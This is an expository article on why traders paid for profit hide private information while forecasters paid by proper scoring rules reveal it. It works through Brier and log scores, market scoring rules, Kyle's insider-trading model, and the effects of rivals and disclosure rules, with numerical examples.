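# Why agents rewarded for trading profit conceal beliefs that scoring rules would elicit

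## How does paying for trading profit differ from paying for an accurate forecast?

Information elicitation is the study of how to pay people, firms or computer programs (all called agents) to reveal what they know about uncertain events. Much of the field relies on two tools. A sponsor who wants a probability can ask one agent and pay by a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment based on the reported probability and the outcome. Or the sponsor can open a prediction market, where many agents trade contracts on the event for profit, and infer the probability from the price. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, by Frongillo and Waggoner, divides the field roughly this way, with scoring rules as incentives for single agents and markets as incentives for groups.

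Both arrangements pay for knowledge, but a trader's knowledge can lose its value when it spreads. A forecaster paid by a scoring rule can publish the forecast and still collect the same payment, whereas a trader who publishes before trading may lose the profit because the price has already moved. In some important cases, traders therefore hide what they believe and scored forecasters state it. But some markets lead traders to reveal everything at once, and some scoring schemes reward a false report more than a truthful one.

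*Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* (Chen, Reeves and colleagues) describes a company that wants to know whether a product will launch on time and asks its staff to trade a contract that pays $1 if it does. Suppose the staff in general put the chance at 0.5, but one engineer has seen a test result that nobody else has seen and puts it at 0.8. The test result is private information, meaning evidence about an outcome that one agent holds and the others lack. The company would like to know the engineer's belief, which is 0.8.

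### Paying for the forecast

The best-known scoring rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that the scoring systems of the day tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. The proposed cure was to ask for probabilities and score them by squared error. For a single yes-or-no event the Brier score is (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double.)

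Why does this formula draw out the belief? Let the engineer believe p and report q. With probability p the launch is on time and the loss is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it is late and the loss is q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The right-hand side comes from multiplying out and regrouping. Its last term, p(1 − p), reflects the uncertainty of the launch itself and doesn't depend on the report. The other term is zero when q equals p and positive everywhere else, so the engineer does best by reporting p. With p = 0.8, the average penalty is 0.16 for an honest report and 0.20 for a report of either 0.6 or 1.0, so overstating the belief by 0.2 raises the penalty as much as understating it by 0.2.

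A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected payment than the agent's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of this property in 1956.

Many sensible-looking formulas lack the property. Suppose the company paid the engineer, in dollars, the probability placed on whatever happened. If the engineer believed the probability of an event was 0.8, reporting 0.8 would earn 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = $0.68 on average, while reporting 1.0 would earn $0.80. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this the linear score and reject it despite its "intuitive appeal" because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate.

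The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, where higher is better. The engineer's expected score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), and its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. In natural logarithms, an honest 0.8 scores about −0.50 on average and a report of 0.6 about −0.59. In practice, the two rules differ at the extremes, where an engineer who reports 1.0 and turns out wrong has a log score of minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier loss is 1. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and another, Metaculus, uses the log score.

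A general result underlies both. Gneiting and Raftery prove in a broad form that proper scoring rules correspond to convex functions, or curves that bend upwards. Wang and Yu (2026) give a short argument for it in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, using the curve of an honest forecaster's expected score against the forecaster's belief. A forecaster who believes p but reports q receives, on average, the height at p of the tangent to the curve at q. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so misreporting can never raise the expected score. For the Brier score, negated so that higher is better, the curve is −p(1 − p). At 0.8, the tangent drawn at 0.6 has height −0.20 and the curve has height −0.16, which are the two numbers from the calculation above.

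The derivation assumes that the engineer wants the highest expected payment. According to Hanson (2007), *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, this requires the agent to be risk-neutral and to value money equally whichever way the event turns out. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date may not meet these conditions.

### Paying for the profit

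A trader's profit is quantity times the difference between value and price. The contract is worth $0.80 to the engineer and sells for $0.50. Buying 100 contracts at that price gives an expected profit of 100 × (0.80 − 0.50) = $30.

Now suppose the engineer emails the figure of 0.8 to the whole staff before buying, and the staff believe it. Nobody will sell for less than $0.80 any more, so the expected profit is 100 × (0.80 − 0.80) = 0. The email doesn't make the forecast any less accurate, and the engineer's expected loss under the Brier score is still 0.16. The expected profit came from the gap between the engineer's belief and the price, which the email closed. A trader therefore earns nothing from a probability that everyone already shares, even though a forecaster can still receive a good score for reporting it.

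Even traders who stay silent reveal some of what they know when they place an order. A colleague who receives the engineer's offer to buy at $0.55 may wonder what the engineer knows. Chen and colleagues describe the extreme case, given by the no-trade theorems. Rational, risk-neutral traders who start from the same prior beliefs will not trade at all in a market without a subsidy, however different their information, because each offer makes the other side reconsider. Trade still happens in real markets partly because noise traders place orders that carry no information, which hide the orders of informed traders. Even then, a large purchase raises the price the buyer pays, an effect called price impact, so the informed trader in Albert Kyle's 1985 model of insider trading buys gradually.

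Market prices still reflect traders' information. Hanson cites markets inside Hewlett-Packard that beat the official sales forecasts six times out of eight, and the Iowa Electronic Markets, which came closer than major polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 591 comparisons. It is still unclear how much of their information individual traders reveal, and how soon.

### A profit that is also a score

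So far the two kinds of pay look like opposites, but Hanson showed how to build a market in which they coincide. In a market scoring rule the sponsor posts a starting probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with a new one. Whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced:

payment = s(new, y) − s(old, y),

where s is a proper scoring rule, counted so that higher is better, and y is the outcome. With the Brier score this becomes (old − y)² − (new − y)².

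Suppose the engineer moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.8. If the product launches on time, the payment is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. If it launches late, the payment is 0.25 − 0.64 = −0.39. The engineer believes the probability of an on-time launch is 0.8, so the expected payment is 0.8 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.09.

One can describe the same transaction as a purchase. Wang and Yu give the pricing formula for the automated market maker (a program that quotes prices and takes the other side of every trade) that matches the Brier score, and in it the price rises in a straight line with the number of contracts sold. To lift the price from 0.5 to 0.8 the engineer buys 0.6 of a contract at an average price of 0.65. Quantity times value minus price is then 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.65), which is again 0.09. Here is how the engineer fares by stopping at other points:

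| New probability | Contracts bought | Average price | Expected profit | Expected Brier loss of the new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

In every row, the profit and the loss add up to 0.25, the expected loss of the old forecast. The engineer cannot change the old forecast, so the only way to raise the profit is to lower the new forecast's loss. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.8 minimizes that loss. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general principle that adding an amount that depends only on the outcome does not change a forecaster's best report. A trader with a single move in such a market therefore maximizes expected trading profit by being truthful.

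The sponsor pays for these honest forecasts. When several people move the probability in turn, each pays the score of the forecast they replace and receives the score of their own. The intermediate payments cancel, so the sponsor owes only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's. Starting from 0.5 under the Brier score, that difference cannot exceed 0.25 per contract market, however many people trade. The engineer is still better off not sending the email, because a colleague who reads it can move the probability to 0.8 first and take the 0.09.

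### What decides whether concealment pays

The engineer's candor depends less on the pay being called "profit" than on whether others learn from what the engineer does, whether the engineer acts again afterwards, and whether the pay depends on what others do.

Suppose a forecaster posts a public probability of rain every morning and earns a fee based on the Brier score. The whole town learns from the forecasts, and the forecaster returns the next day, but the forecaster still does best by reporting honestly because nothing the town does with a forecast affects the fee. The engineer with one move in a market scoring rule is in a slightly different position, because the engineer's pay depends on the starting price, which colleagues set. However, they set it before the engineer arrived, and nothing they do later can change the payment.

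If the engineer can trade twice, colleagues who learned from the first trade will set the price at which the second one starts, so the engineer has a reason to care what they learned. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) states that reporting true beliefs is optimal for traders who ignore how their reports affect profit from future trades. An agent that maximises the reward of its current action and ignores later ones is called myopic. A trader who looks ahead may still be honest, depending on how the traders' pieces of information fit together, but the scoring rule alone no longer ensures it. The same problem arises with the email, because people who have read it can move the price before the engineer buys.

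Pay that depends on others can also give an agent reason to misreport its belief when it acts only once. In a dynamic parimutuel market, which resembles racetrack betting, the winners split the pool of money, so the value of a bet depends on the bets that come after it. Chen and Reeves's paper on bluffing analyzes a trader who bets once, starting from a market probability of 0.5, and expects a perfectly informed trader to follow. A trader with belief p does best to move the probability only as far as p², and to stay out if p² is below one half. Our engineer, whose belief is 0.8, would stop at 0.64. The engineer holds back because the follower's money will dilute the winnings, not to hide information, since the follower already knows the outcome. Forecasting contests that give everything to a single winner also distort the incentive to forecast accurately, as Frongillo and Waggoner note.

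### Reticence, bluffing and dissimulation

Truthful trading means moving the price to one's own belief at the first opportunity. The mildest departure from this is reticence, which means delaying a trade, abstaining, or moving the price only part of the way. For example, a reticent engineer might move the price from 0.5 to 0.6 this week and leave the rest of the move for next week. This trade still moves the price toward the engineer's belief, so colleagues who rely on it are better informed than before, but less so than if the engineer had traded truthfully.

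A trader can go further and bluff, trading against its own information to mislead others and profit later from their error. In the Brier market, the engineer could sell until the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, at an expected loss of 0.07. If colleagues take this for bad news and push the price down to 0.3, the engineer can buy until it reaches 0.8, for an expected gain of 0.25. The net expected gain is 0.18, twice the honest profit. But the extra profit depends on misleading the colleagues. If they ignore the sale, the two trades together bring in 0.09, the same as trading honestly, and if somebody else corrects the price first, the engineer is left with the expected loss of 0.07.

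Dissimulation means adding random trades so that observers cannot infer the information behind the real ones. The term comes from Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, who studied company insiders who must by law disclose their trades after making them. Such an insider weighs the profit on today's trade against the future profit lost through disclosure, and adds some randomness to make the disclosed trades harder to interpret. Huddart and colleagues distinguish this from manipulation. The random part is meant to obscure the insider's information, and it is as likely to push the price towards the truth as away from it. However, it can lead an insider with good news to sell shares on a given day, and an observer who sees only that sale cannot tell it from a bluff.

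## Why does a trader who knows the true value reveal it slowly?

The standard explanation of why an informed trader reveals what they know slowly comes from *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985), which models trading in a single asset whose true value v becomes public once trading ends. One trader, the insider, knows v from the start. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers set the price and take the other side of everyone's orders.

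Trading takes place in a two-step auction. The insider orders x shares and the noise traders together order u shares, with a negative number meaning a sale. Neither knows what the other has ordered or what the price will be. The market makers then see the total, x + u, but not its two parts, and set one price for all the shares, equal to their best estimate of v given the total. Kyle notes that competition would lead to this price, since market makers who bid against each other for the order drive their expected profit to zero.

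Before the auction, the market makers believe v is normally distributed around the current price p0, with standard deviation σv. The noise traders' order is normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation σu. The example below uses σv = $10 and σu = 1,000 shares.

Kyle's insider knows the value exactly, whereas the engineer in the product-launch market had only a belief of 0.8. Caldentey and Stacchetti point out in *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* (2007) that the results would be the same if the insider had only an unbiased signal of the value.

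### One auction

Suppose the market makers raise the price by λ dollars for every share of net buying, so that the price is p0 + λ(x + u). The number λ measures price impact. Because the noise traders' order averages zero, an insider who buys x shares expects to pay p0 + λx for each of them and expects a profit of

(v − p0 − λx)x.

Each extra share adds to the quantity but also raises the price of all the others. The slope of the expression is v − p0 − 2λx, which is zero at

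x = (v − p0)/2λ.

Buying twice as many shares would bring the expected price all the way to v and leave no profit.

The market makers, for their part, need a λ that makes the price right on average when the insider trades this way. Turning the last formula round, each share the insider buys is evidence that v lies another 2λ dollars above p0. But any given share in the total may have come from a noise trader. With normally distributed orders, the best estimate is that the insider accounts for the same fraction of the total order as of its variance. So for each share in the total, the market makers' estimate of v should rise by 2λ times that fraction, while the price rises by λ. The two agree only if the fraction is one half, which means that the insider's orders vary exactly as much as the noise traders' orders do. The insider's order has a standard deviation of σv/2λ. Setting this equal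 to σu gives

λ = σv/2σu.

In the example λ is 10/2,000, or half a cent per share. If the insider knows that the asset is worth $10 more than its price, the choice looks like this:

| Shares bought | Expected price rise | Expected profit per share | Expected total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $2.50 | $7.50 | $3,750 |
| 1,000 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5,000 |
| 1,500 | $7.50 | $2.50 | $3,750 |
| 2,000 | $10.00 | $0 | $0 |

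The insider buys 1,000 shares and moves the price only halfway to the true value, even though there is no later auction to trade in. Every share in Kyle's auction costs the final price, so buying more makes all the shares more expensive. The engineer with one move in a market scoring rule pushed the price all the way, because buying more there didn't raise the cost of the earlier purchases.

Trading removes half of the market makers' initial uncertainty about the value, as measured by variance. The variance of the price change is λ² times the variance of the total order, or λ² × 2σu², which equals σv²/2. In the example, the remaining variance falls from 100 to 50, and the standard deviation from $10 to about $7.10. The amount of noise trading doesn't affect how informative the price is, because if noise trading doubles, λ halves and the insider trades twice as much, for twice the profit.

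The insider's profit comes from the noise traders, whose buying pushes the price up and whose selling pushes it down. This costs them λσu² on average, which is $5,000 here. The insider expects to earn the same amount, averaged over all the values the asset might have, and the market makers break even. In *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium*, Monteiro and Tourky (2026) prove that no other insider strategy could cost the noise traders more, so long as the market makers price correctly. In an equilibrium, the insider's orders are the best response to the pricing rule, and the prices are correct given those orders. Kyle showed that there is only one equilibrium in which orders and prices follow linear formulas, but left open whether there were nonlinear ones. Monteiro and Tourky use their result to show that there are none.

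### Several auctions

When there are several auctions before v becomes public, a purchase in one auction earns the insider a profit but also moves the price towards v, and the insider must trade at that new price in the next auction. Kyle finds the best balance between current and later profits by working backwards from the last auction.

The last auction is the case above. If the gap between value and price is g dollars when it opens, the insider expects g²/4λ from it. Kyle shows that in every earlier auction too, the profit the insider expects from the auctions still to come has the form αg² + δ, where g is the gap that remains. The number α measures how valuable a remaining gap is. The constant δ arises because noise traders will also move the price, and the insider can profit from their mistakes in either direction. At an auction that opens with a gap of g, the insider therefore chooses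 x to maximise

(g − λx)x + α(g − λx)².

The first term is the profit on this trade. The second is the later profit, which shrinks as the purchase closes the gap. The best order is

x = (g/2λ) × (1 − 2αλ)/(1 − αλ).

At the last auction α is zero, so the second factor is 1 and the insider buys g/2λ, as before. At earlier auctions the factor is below 1, so the insider buys less than a trader with only one chance to trade would buy at the same λ.

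Meanwhile the market makers calculate λ for each auction from how strongly they expect the insider to trade and how much variance is left. Each side's numbers depend on the other's, and Kyle proves that only one set of straight-line rules fits them all. Çetin and Larsen (2023), in *Is Kyle's equilibrium model stable?*, give the solution for three auctions. Here it is in the units of the example, with the same total amount of noise trading spread evenly over the three auctions and an asset that starts out $10 too cheap:

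| Auction | Insider's expected order | Expected price rise | Initial variance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 shares | $2.25 | 78% |
| 2 | 339 shares | $2.39 | 54% |
| 3 | 423 shares | $2.68 | 27% |

The insider's orders grow even as the gap between the price and the true value, v, shrinks. Per dollar of gap, the insider buys about two and a half times as many shares in the last auction as in the first. By the end, the price has moved about 73% of the way to v, compared with 50% in a single auction, and the insider's expected profit has risen from $5,000 to about $6,870. Trading more often therefore helps both the insider and anyone using the closing price to estimate v. But the price after the first auction reveals less about v than the price from a single auction would.

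### Continuous trading

Kyle then shrinks the time between auctions towards zero, keeping the day's noise trading the same. In the limit, the price impact is constant at λ = σv/σu, or one cent per share in the example. The remaining variance falls linearly, with half left at midday and none at the close. The insider with a $10 gap expects to buy about 1,000 shares at an even pace through the day while the price climbs the full $10.

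The insider's expected profit, averaged over all possible asset values, is now σvσu, or $10,000, which is double the profit from one auction. An insider who knows the asset is underpriced by $10 also expects to make $10,000 instead of $5,000.

Under Kyle's formulas, an insider in the example with a gap of g dollars expects to make 50g² dollars from a single auction and 50g² + 5,000 from continuous trading. The extra $5,000 doesn't depend on the gap. An insider who learns at the opening that the price is exactly right expects nothing from a single auction but still expects $5,000 from a day of continuous trading. Noise traders will keep pushing the price away from v, and the insider can profit by pushing it back. Knowledge of v therefore stays valuable until the announcement, provided nobody else has it. Publishing v at the opening would give up both the 50g² and the $5,000.

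The insider earns more than in the single auction even though each share moves the price twice as much. An insider who buys in small pieces pays a rising price, as the engineer did in the market scoring rule, and only the last piece costs the full $10 extra. The average share costs $5 extra, so 1,000 shares bring in the same $5,000 as before. The insider also profits from correcting the noise traders' effect on the price.

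Kyle finds that when λ is constant, the insider does equally well with any timing that brings the price to v by the close. Back (1992), in *Insider Trading in Continuous Time*, likewise finds that the insider has many equally good strategies, though none of them includes a sudden large order. Information enters the price at a constant rate because of what the market makers can consistently expect. If they expected most of it to arrive in the morning, they would make λ high in the morning and low in the afternoon, when there was little left to learn. The insider would then do better to wait, contrary to what they expected.

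Anyone could make money from a falling λ. Suppose each share traded moved the price by one cent in the morning and half a cent in the afternoon. A trader could buy 1,000 shares in small pieces in the morning, pushing the price up by $10 and paying an average of $5 above the opening price. Selling them in the afternoon would lower the price by only $5, so they would sell for an average of $7.50 above the opening price. The profit would be $2,500, and trading ten times as many shares would make a hundred times the profit.

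λ cannot keep rising either. If it did, the insider would move the price all the way to v while trading was still cheap. Later orders would then carry no information, and the market makers would have no reason to adjust the price in response. λ must therefore be constant, so information enters the price at a constant rate.

### Why the insider neither bluffs nor adds noise

The insider in this model never sells when the price is below the true value or buys when it is above. Such a bluff would raise later profits, but by less than it costs. In the three-auction example, suppose the insider sells 311 shares in the first auction instead of buying them. The price falls by about $2.25, which widens the gap between price and value, so the insider can expect to earn about $4,400 more in the last two auctions than after buying. But each share sold is worth $12.25 more than it fetches, a loss of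 about $3,800, and the insider forgoes the $2,400 that buying would have earned. The bluff therefore lowers expected profit by about $1,800.

The engineer's bluff in the Brier market worked only because colleagues then pushed the probability down further. Kyle's market makers draw the right conclusion from a sale when they set the price, so they don't push it down again afterwards. Bluffing could still be profitable if λ were high enough now relative to its later values, but Kyle's equilibrium rules this out by requiring αλ to be below 1 at every auction.

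Adding random trades doesn't help either. In the table for one auction, an insider who tosses a coin between buying 500 shares and buying 1,500 expects $3,750, whereas buying 1,000 for certain brings $5,000. The insider gains nothing from the coin toss because the market makers can't see it. Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, explains that the insider is choosing an order against a fixed belief about how insiders trade, so secret randomness only moves the order away from its best size. If the market makers came to expect noisier orders, they would lower λ, but the insider would then earn more by leaving the noise out. The noise traders' orders already hide the insider's. Insiders do randomise in the study by Huddart and colleagues, because other people can see their trades afterwards.

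Both conclusions depend on the normal distribution. Kühn and Lorenz (2023), in *Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games*, study versions of the model in which the value and the orders can take only a limited number of levels, and find that equilibrium generally requires the insider to randomise. Vives describes a related model by Back and Baruch in which the asset has two possible values, traders arrive one at a time, and the market makers see each trade. In that model the insider randomises between trading and waiting, and in some circumstances trades in the wrong direction. A prediction-market contract that pays $1 or nothing also has two possible values, so the absence of bluffing in Kyle's model is weak evidence that traders in such a market won't bluff.

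### What the result depends on

The insider in Kyle's model can safely wait because nobody else knows the true value, v. Equally informed rivals might move the price while the insider waited.

The insider also knows when the information will expire. Any gap that remains at the announcement earns the insider nothing, so the insider trades on it more intensely as the announcement approaches. In the continuous version of the example, the insider starts the day buying at a rate of 100 shares a day for each dollar of gap. When a tenth of the day remains, the rate is 1,000 shares a day for each dollar. Caldentey and Stacchetti replace the fixed date with a random one, in a model where news keeps reaching the insider. The insider still releases the initial information gradually, and has released all of it by a definite time even if the announcement hasn't come.

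Some evidence suggests that real traders pace themselves in this way. Jiang, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Trading Against the Random Expiration of Private Information*, examined 36,352 company filings that a US government contractor had accidentally sent to paying subscribers an average of 78 minutes before the public could see them. At hours of the day when the delay before public release was usually longer, the subscribers took longer to make their first trade and traded more patiently. Because they were a small group of investors rather than a single insider, the study tests the effect of the deadline better than it tests the whole model. Koudijs, in *'Those Who Know Most'*, found a similar pattern in eighteenth-century Amsterdam, where ships brought both public news and private information. Prices absorbed the private information more slowly when insiders expected it to stay private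 longer.

Risk neutrality matters because an insider who trades slowly is exposed to price changes caused by noise traders. Kyle's insider accepts this risk because he cares only about the average outcome. More noise trading leaves the price equally informative in Kyle's model, because the insider expands his orders to match. Kyle notes that this would not hold for a risk-averse insider, who would expand them by too little.

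Without noise traders, the insider would have no profit to protect. The market makers would know that every order came from the insider and would charge the full value, much as in the no-trade theorems. As long as there is some noise, the insider in the model releases information at the same pace regardless of the amount. Less noise only reduces the insider's profit, which is proportional to σu. A company that wants its staff to trade on what they know therefore can't speed up an informed employee of this kind by keeping casual bettors out of the market, and doing so would make the employee's information less profitable.

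Finally, the insider and the market makers must arrive at matching strategies. Çetin and Larsen tested what happens if they start slightly away from Kyle's equilibrium and take turns making the best response to each other. They return to it with one or two auctions, but not with three or more. In one calculation, an error in the tenth decimal place of the noise traders' variance led the process to a different end point, where the insider trades against the gap between value and price in the second auction. Kyle's conditions rule out this end point as an equilibrium because it requires purchases to lower the price in that auction. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that traders who learn by trial and error, whether people or programs, would necessarily settle on the patient strategy.

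## Do rivals or disclosure rules force the information out?

Kyle's insider can trade slowly without losing his advantage because nobody else knows the true value v and nobody can pick his orders out of the total. The information usually comes out sooner if a rival also knows v or if the law makes insiders publish their trades. But rivals who know different things may end up waiting for each other, and an insider who has to publish his trades has a reason to make some of them at random.

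### Rivals who know the same thing

In the single-auction example, where each share moved the price by half a cent and the asset was $10 too cheap, the lone insider bought 1,000 shares and expected to earn $5,000. Two insiders could agree to buy 500 each and expect $2,500 apiece. But if one buys 500, the other expects a profit of (10 − 2.50 − 0.005x)x from buying x shares, which is highest at x = 750. Buying 750 raises the second insider's expected profit to about $2,810 and cuts the first's to $1,875. The only equilibrium is for each to buy about 667 shares, because neither can then gain by changing their own order. The price rises two-thirds of the way to v, and each expects to earn about $2,220. With M insiders, the price rises M/(M + 1) of the way.

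Further auctions add to the pressure. A lone insider who leaves part of the gap open can trade on it later, whereas an insider with a rival may find that the rival has already closed it. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, extended Kyle's model to several insiders who all know v. Solving their model for the three auctions of the earlier example gives the following comparison:

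| | One insider | Two insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Initial variance remaining after auction 1 | 78% | 48% |
| After auction 2 | 54% | 21% |
| After auction 3 | 27% | 7% |
| Expected profit per insider | $6,870 | $3,050 |

The two insiders still hold back a little at first. In a single auction, they would leave only 33% of their private information out of the price. As the auctions get closer together, this restraint matters less, and in the limit the price reflects all of their information immediately, even with only two insiders.

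Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*, found that even an insider with no rivals trades much faster than the insider in Kyle's model if he dislikes risk, because he doesn't know at what prices he will be able to trade later.

### Rivals who know different things

The race depends on the insiders having the same information. Foster and Viswanathan (1996), in *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, gave each trader a separate noisy estimate of the value. Vives reports that in their simulations, prices revealed less when the estimates had less in common, and that traders competed at first but became cautious later.

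*Disclosure, Learning, and Coordination* (Cao, Ma and Ye, 2015) helps explain the caution with a simpler set-up. The asset is worth a publicly known amount plus s1 + s2, and one trader knows s1 while the other knows s2. Market makers see only total orders, so they learn about the sum. Suppose they estimate the sum at about $10. A trader whose own piece is worth $8 now expects the other piece to be worth about $2, and so roughly agrees with the price. The price may still be wrong, but this trader can no longer tell in which direction.

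Let ρ be the correlation between the two pieces given what the public knows. A trader's own piece explains a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the remaining uncertainty about the value, which is all of it when both traders know the same thing (ρ = 1) and half when the pieces are unrelated (ρ = 0). As trading reveals the sum, a high s1 increasingly implies a low s2, so ρ falls towards −1 and the fraction towards zero.

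At that stage each trader needs to learn the other's piece of information in order to profit. The other's orders help reveal it, and each trader can infer those orders better than the market makers can because he can subtract his own from the total. An aggressive order therefore reveals more to the rival than to the market makers, so each trader does better to trade little and let the other go first. Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, solved the continuous-time version and found that from some date onwards, prices are less informative than they would have been with a single informed trader.

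A trader may even bluff when a rival is learning from him. Foster and Viswanathan (1994), in *Strategic Trading with Asymmetrically Informed Traders and Long-Lived Information*, studied a trader who knows everything his rival knows and more. When the shared and exclusive information differ sharply, which seldom happens, the better-informed trader may trade against his own information to keep the rival from working out the rest.

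Such manoeuvres can cause large losses outside finance too. In *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026), two players each push a shared quantity towards a target while watching it through a private, noisy signal. Pooling the signals helps both players, but it helps about ten times as much when their targets are opposed as when they share one. Babichenko attributes the difference to the effort they otherwise spend influencing each other's beliefs.

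### Information that keeps arriving

Kyle's insider learns v once. In Chau and Vayanos's model, which Vives describes, the insider receives news in every period and there is no final date. They found that he reveals his news faster as trading becomes more frequent.

The difference comes from price impact. If the market expected Kyle's insider to hurry, he would wait, because later trades would then move the price less. In Chau and Vayanos's market, every period looks like the one before, so price impact stays the same and the insider gains nothing by waiting. Any impatience then makes him trade at once, whether he discounts future profit or fears that the news will leak or go stale. A continuing flow of news doesn't have this effect by itself. In Back and Pedersen's model, the insider starts with a stock of information and receives more over time, but he still reveals it slowly.

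### Publishing each trade

Company insiders in the United States must report trades in their own firm's shares within two business days, and the regulator publishes the reports. Huddart and colleagues added a similar rule to Kyle's model, so everyone learns the insider's order before the next auction.

Kyle's strategy no longer works under this rule. If the insider always bought 50 shares per dollar of gap, anyone could divide the published order by 50 and work out v. The market makers would then keep the price at that value no matter how many shares people ordered. The insider could exploit this by placing a misleading first order and then trading unlimited amounts at the wrong price. So no predictable strategy can be an equilibrium when the insider receives all his information at the start.

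Instead, the insider orders

x = β(v − p*) + z,

where p* is the market makers' estimate of v after the latest publication and z is a random number of shares, averaging zero. Gong and Liu (2011), in *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition*, give formulas for two auctions. With the example's noise trading split evenly between them, β is 50 shares per dollar in the first auction and 100 in the second. The random part has a standard deviation of 500 shares in the first auction and is absent from the second, after which there is nothing left to protect. Each share ordered moves the price by half a cent. Once the market makers see the insider's own order, they replace that price change with one cent for each share he bought.

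An insider facing a $10 gap then has these prospects:

| First order | Expected profit on it | Gap after publication | Expected profit in auction 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 500 | −$6,250 | $15 | $11,250 | $5,000 |
| None | $0 | $10 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Buy 500 | $3,750 | $5 | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| Buy 1,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |

The total is the same in every row because, for a gap of g dollars,

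(g − λx)x + (g − 2λx)²/4λ = g²/4λ,

whatever x is. The insider therefore loses nothing by choosing at random, whereas in Kyle's model any departure from the best order cost him money. The market makers' side of the equilibrium determines how much randomness there is. If the whole order were informed, each share bought would be evidence of another two cents of value. The correct revision is one cent, so half the variance of the order must be random. With a $10 gap the insider buys 500 shares on average, but about one time in six he sells.

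When m auctions remain, counting the current one, the random part makes up (m − 1)/m of the order's variance. With ten remaining, nine-tenths of the variance is random. Vives's formulas imply that the informed and random parts are equally variable only when two auctions remain, though he describes them as equally variable in every auction. The whole order always has the same variance as the noise traders' orders.

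Publication makes the price informative sooner, despite the added noise. Without publication, the market makers see the insider's first order only as part of the total, and 69% of the initial variance remains after they see it. With publication, they see his order on its own. Half of the order's variance comes from his information, so only 50% of the initial variance remains. After the second auction, 35% remains without publication and 25% with it.

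The insider's expected profit falls from about $6,200 to $5,000. Publication shows the market makers which orders were not his, so they undo the noise traders' effect on the price before he can profit from correcting it. He therefore expects a profit of 50g² dollars however many auctions there are, and loses the extra $5,000 that Kyle's insider earned from continuous trading.

Disclosure reduces the insider's profit however often auctions are held, but it speeds up the release of information only when they are far apart. As auctions become more frequent, the remaining variance declines linearly to zero with or without disclosure. In a fast market, a disclosure rule therefore reduces the insider's profit and the noise traders' losses but does little to bring the information out earlier.

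### Disclosure with rivals or fresh news

Two insiders who both know v still race to trade on it when they have to publish their trades. Gong and Liu find that the insiders randomise their trades in every auction but the last, yet the information comes out faster than it would without the disclosure rule.

In Cao and colleagues' model, two traders with different information each learn more from the published orders than the public does, because each knows which part of the combined randomness was his own. Publication therefore gives them less reason to wait, and prices are more informative at every date. If their individual information is poor enough, both may earn more than they would without the disclosure rule. With three or more informed traders, disclosure always lowers their profits.

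Fresh information can remove the need for random trades. In *Kyle Meets Friedman*, by Yan, Yang and colleagues, the insider receives a new piece of news before each auction and publishes his trade after it. His expected profit in an auction is proportional to the square root of the information he uses, measured by how much variance his published order removes. Using four times as much information only doubles the profit, so he would like to use the same amount each time.

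Suppose 70% of the trader's information arrives before the first of two auctions and 30% before the second. He uses 50% in each and hides the 20% he saves behind random trades until the second. His profit is proportional to √0.5 + √0.5, or 1.41, compared with 1.38 if he used each piece as it came. If 30% arrives first and 70% second, he has less than the 50% he would like to use in the first auction, so he adds no randomness and his first published order reveals everything he knows so far. This can be an equilibrium because the market makers expect him to have new information in the next auction and keep adjusting the price to orders. Yan and colleagues also find that he saves more if he is less sure how much news is coming.

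### Trading the wrong way without a disclosure rule

An insider may randomise even when no rule requires disclosure. In Back and Baruch's (2004) model, where the asset has one of two values, market makers see each trade as it happens but not who made it. The insider randomises between trading and waiting, so his trades arrive at random times, as uninformed traders' do. Vives notes that when uninformed traders arrive often and trades are small, the outcome is close to the gradual trading in Kyle's model.

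His occasional trades in the wrong direction can be profitable because a visible sale lets him buy later at a lower price, much as a published sale does in the table above. Chakraborty and Yilmaz reached a stronger conclusion for a market whose other participants are unsure whether an insider is present. If there are enough trading periods before the value becomes public, the insider manipulates the price in every equilibrium.

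Disclosure rules can also help company insiders who have no private information. Vives cites a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which such an insider buys shares, reports the purchase, and sells once other traders have taken the report as good news.

### Legal risk

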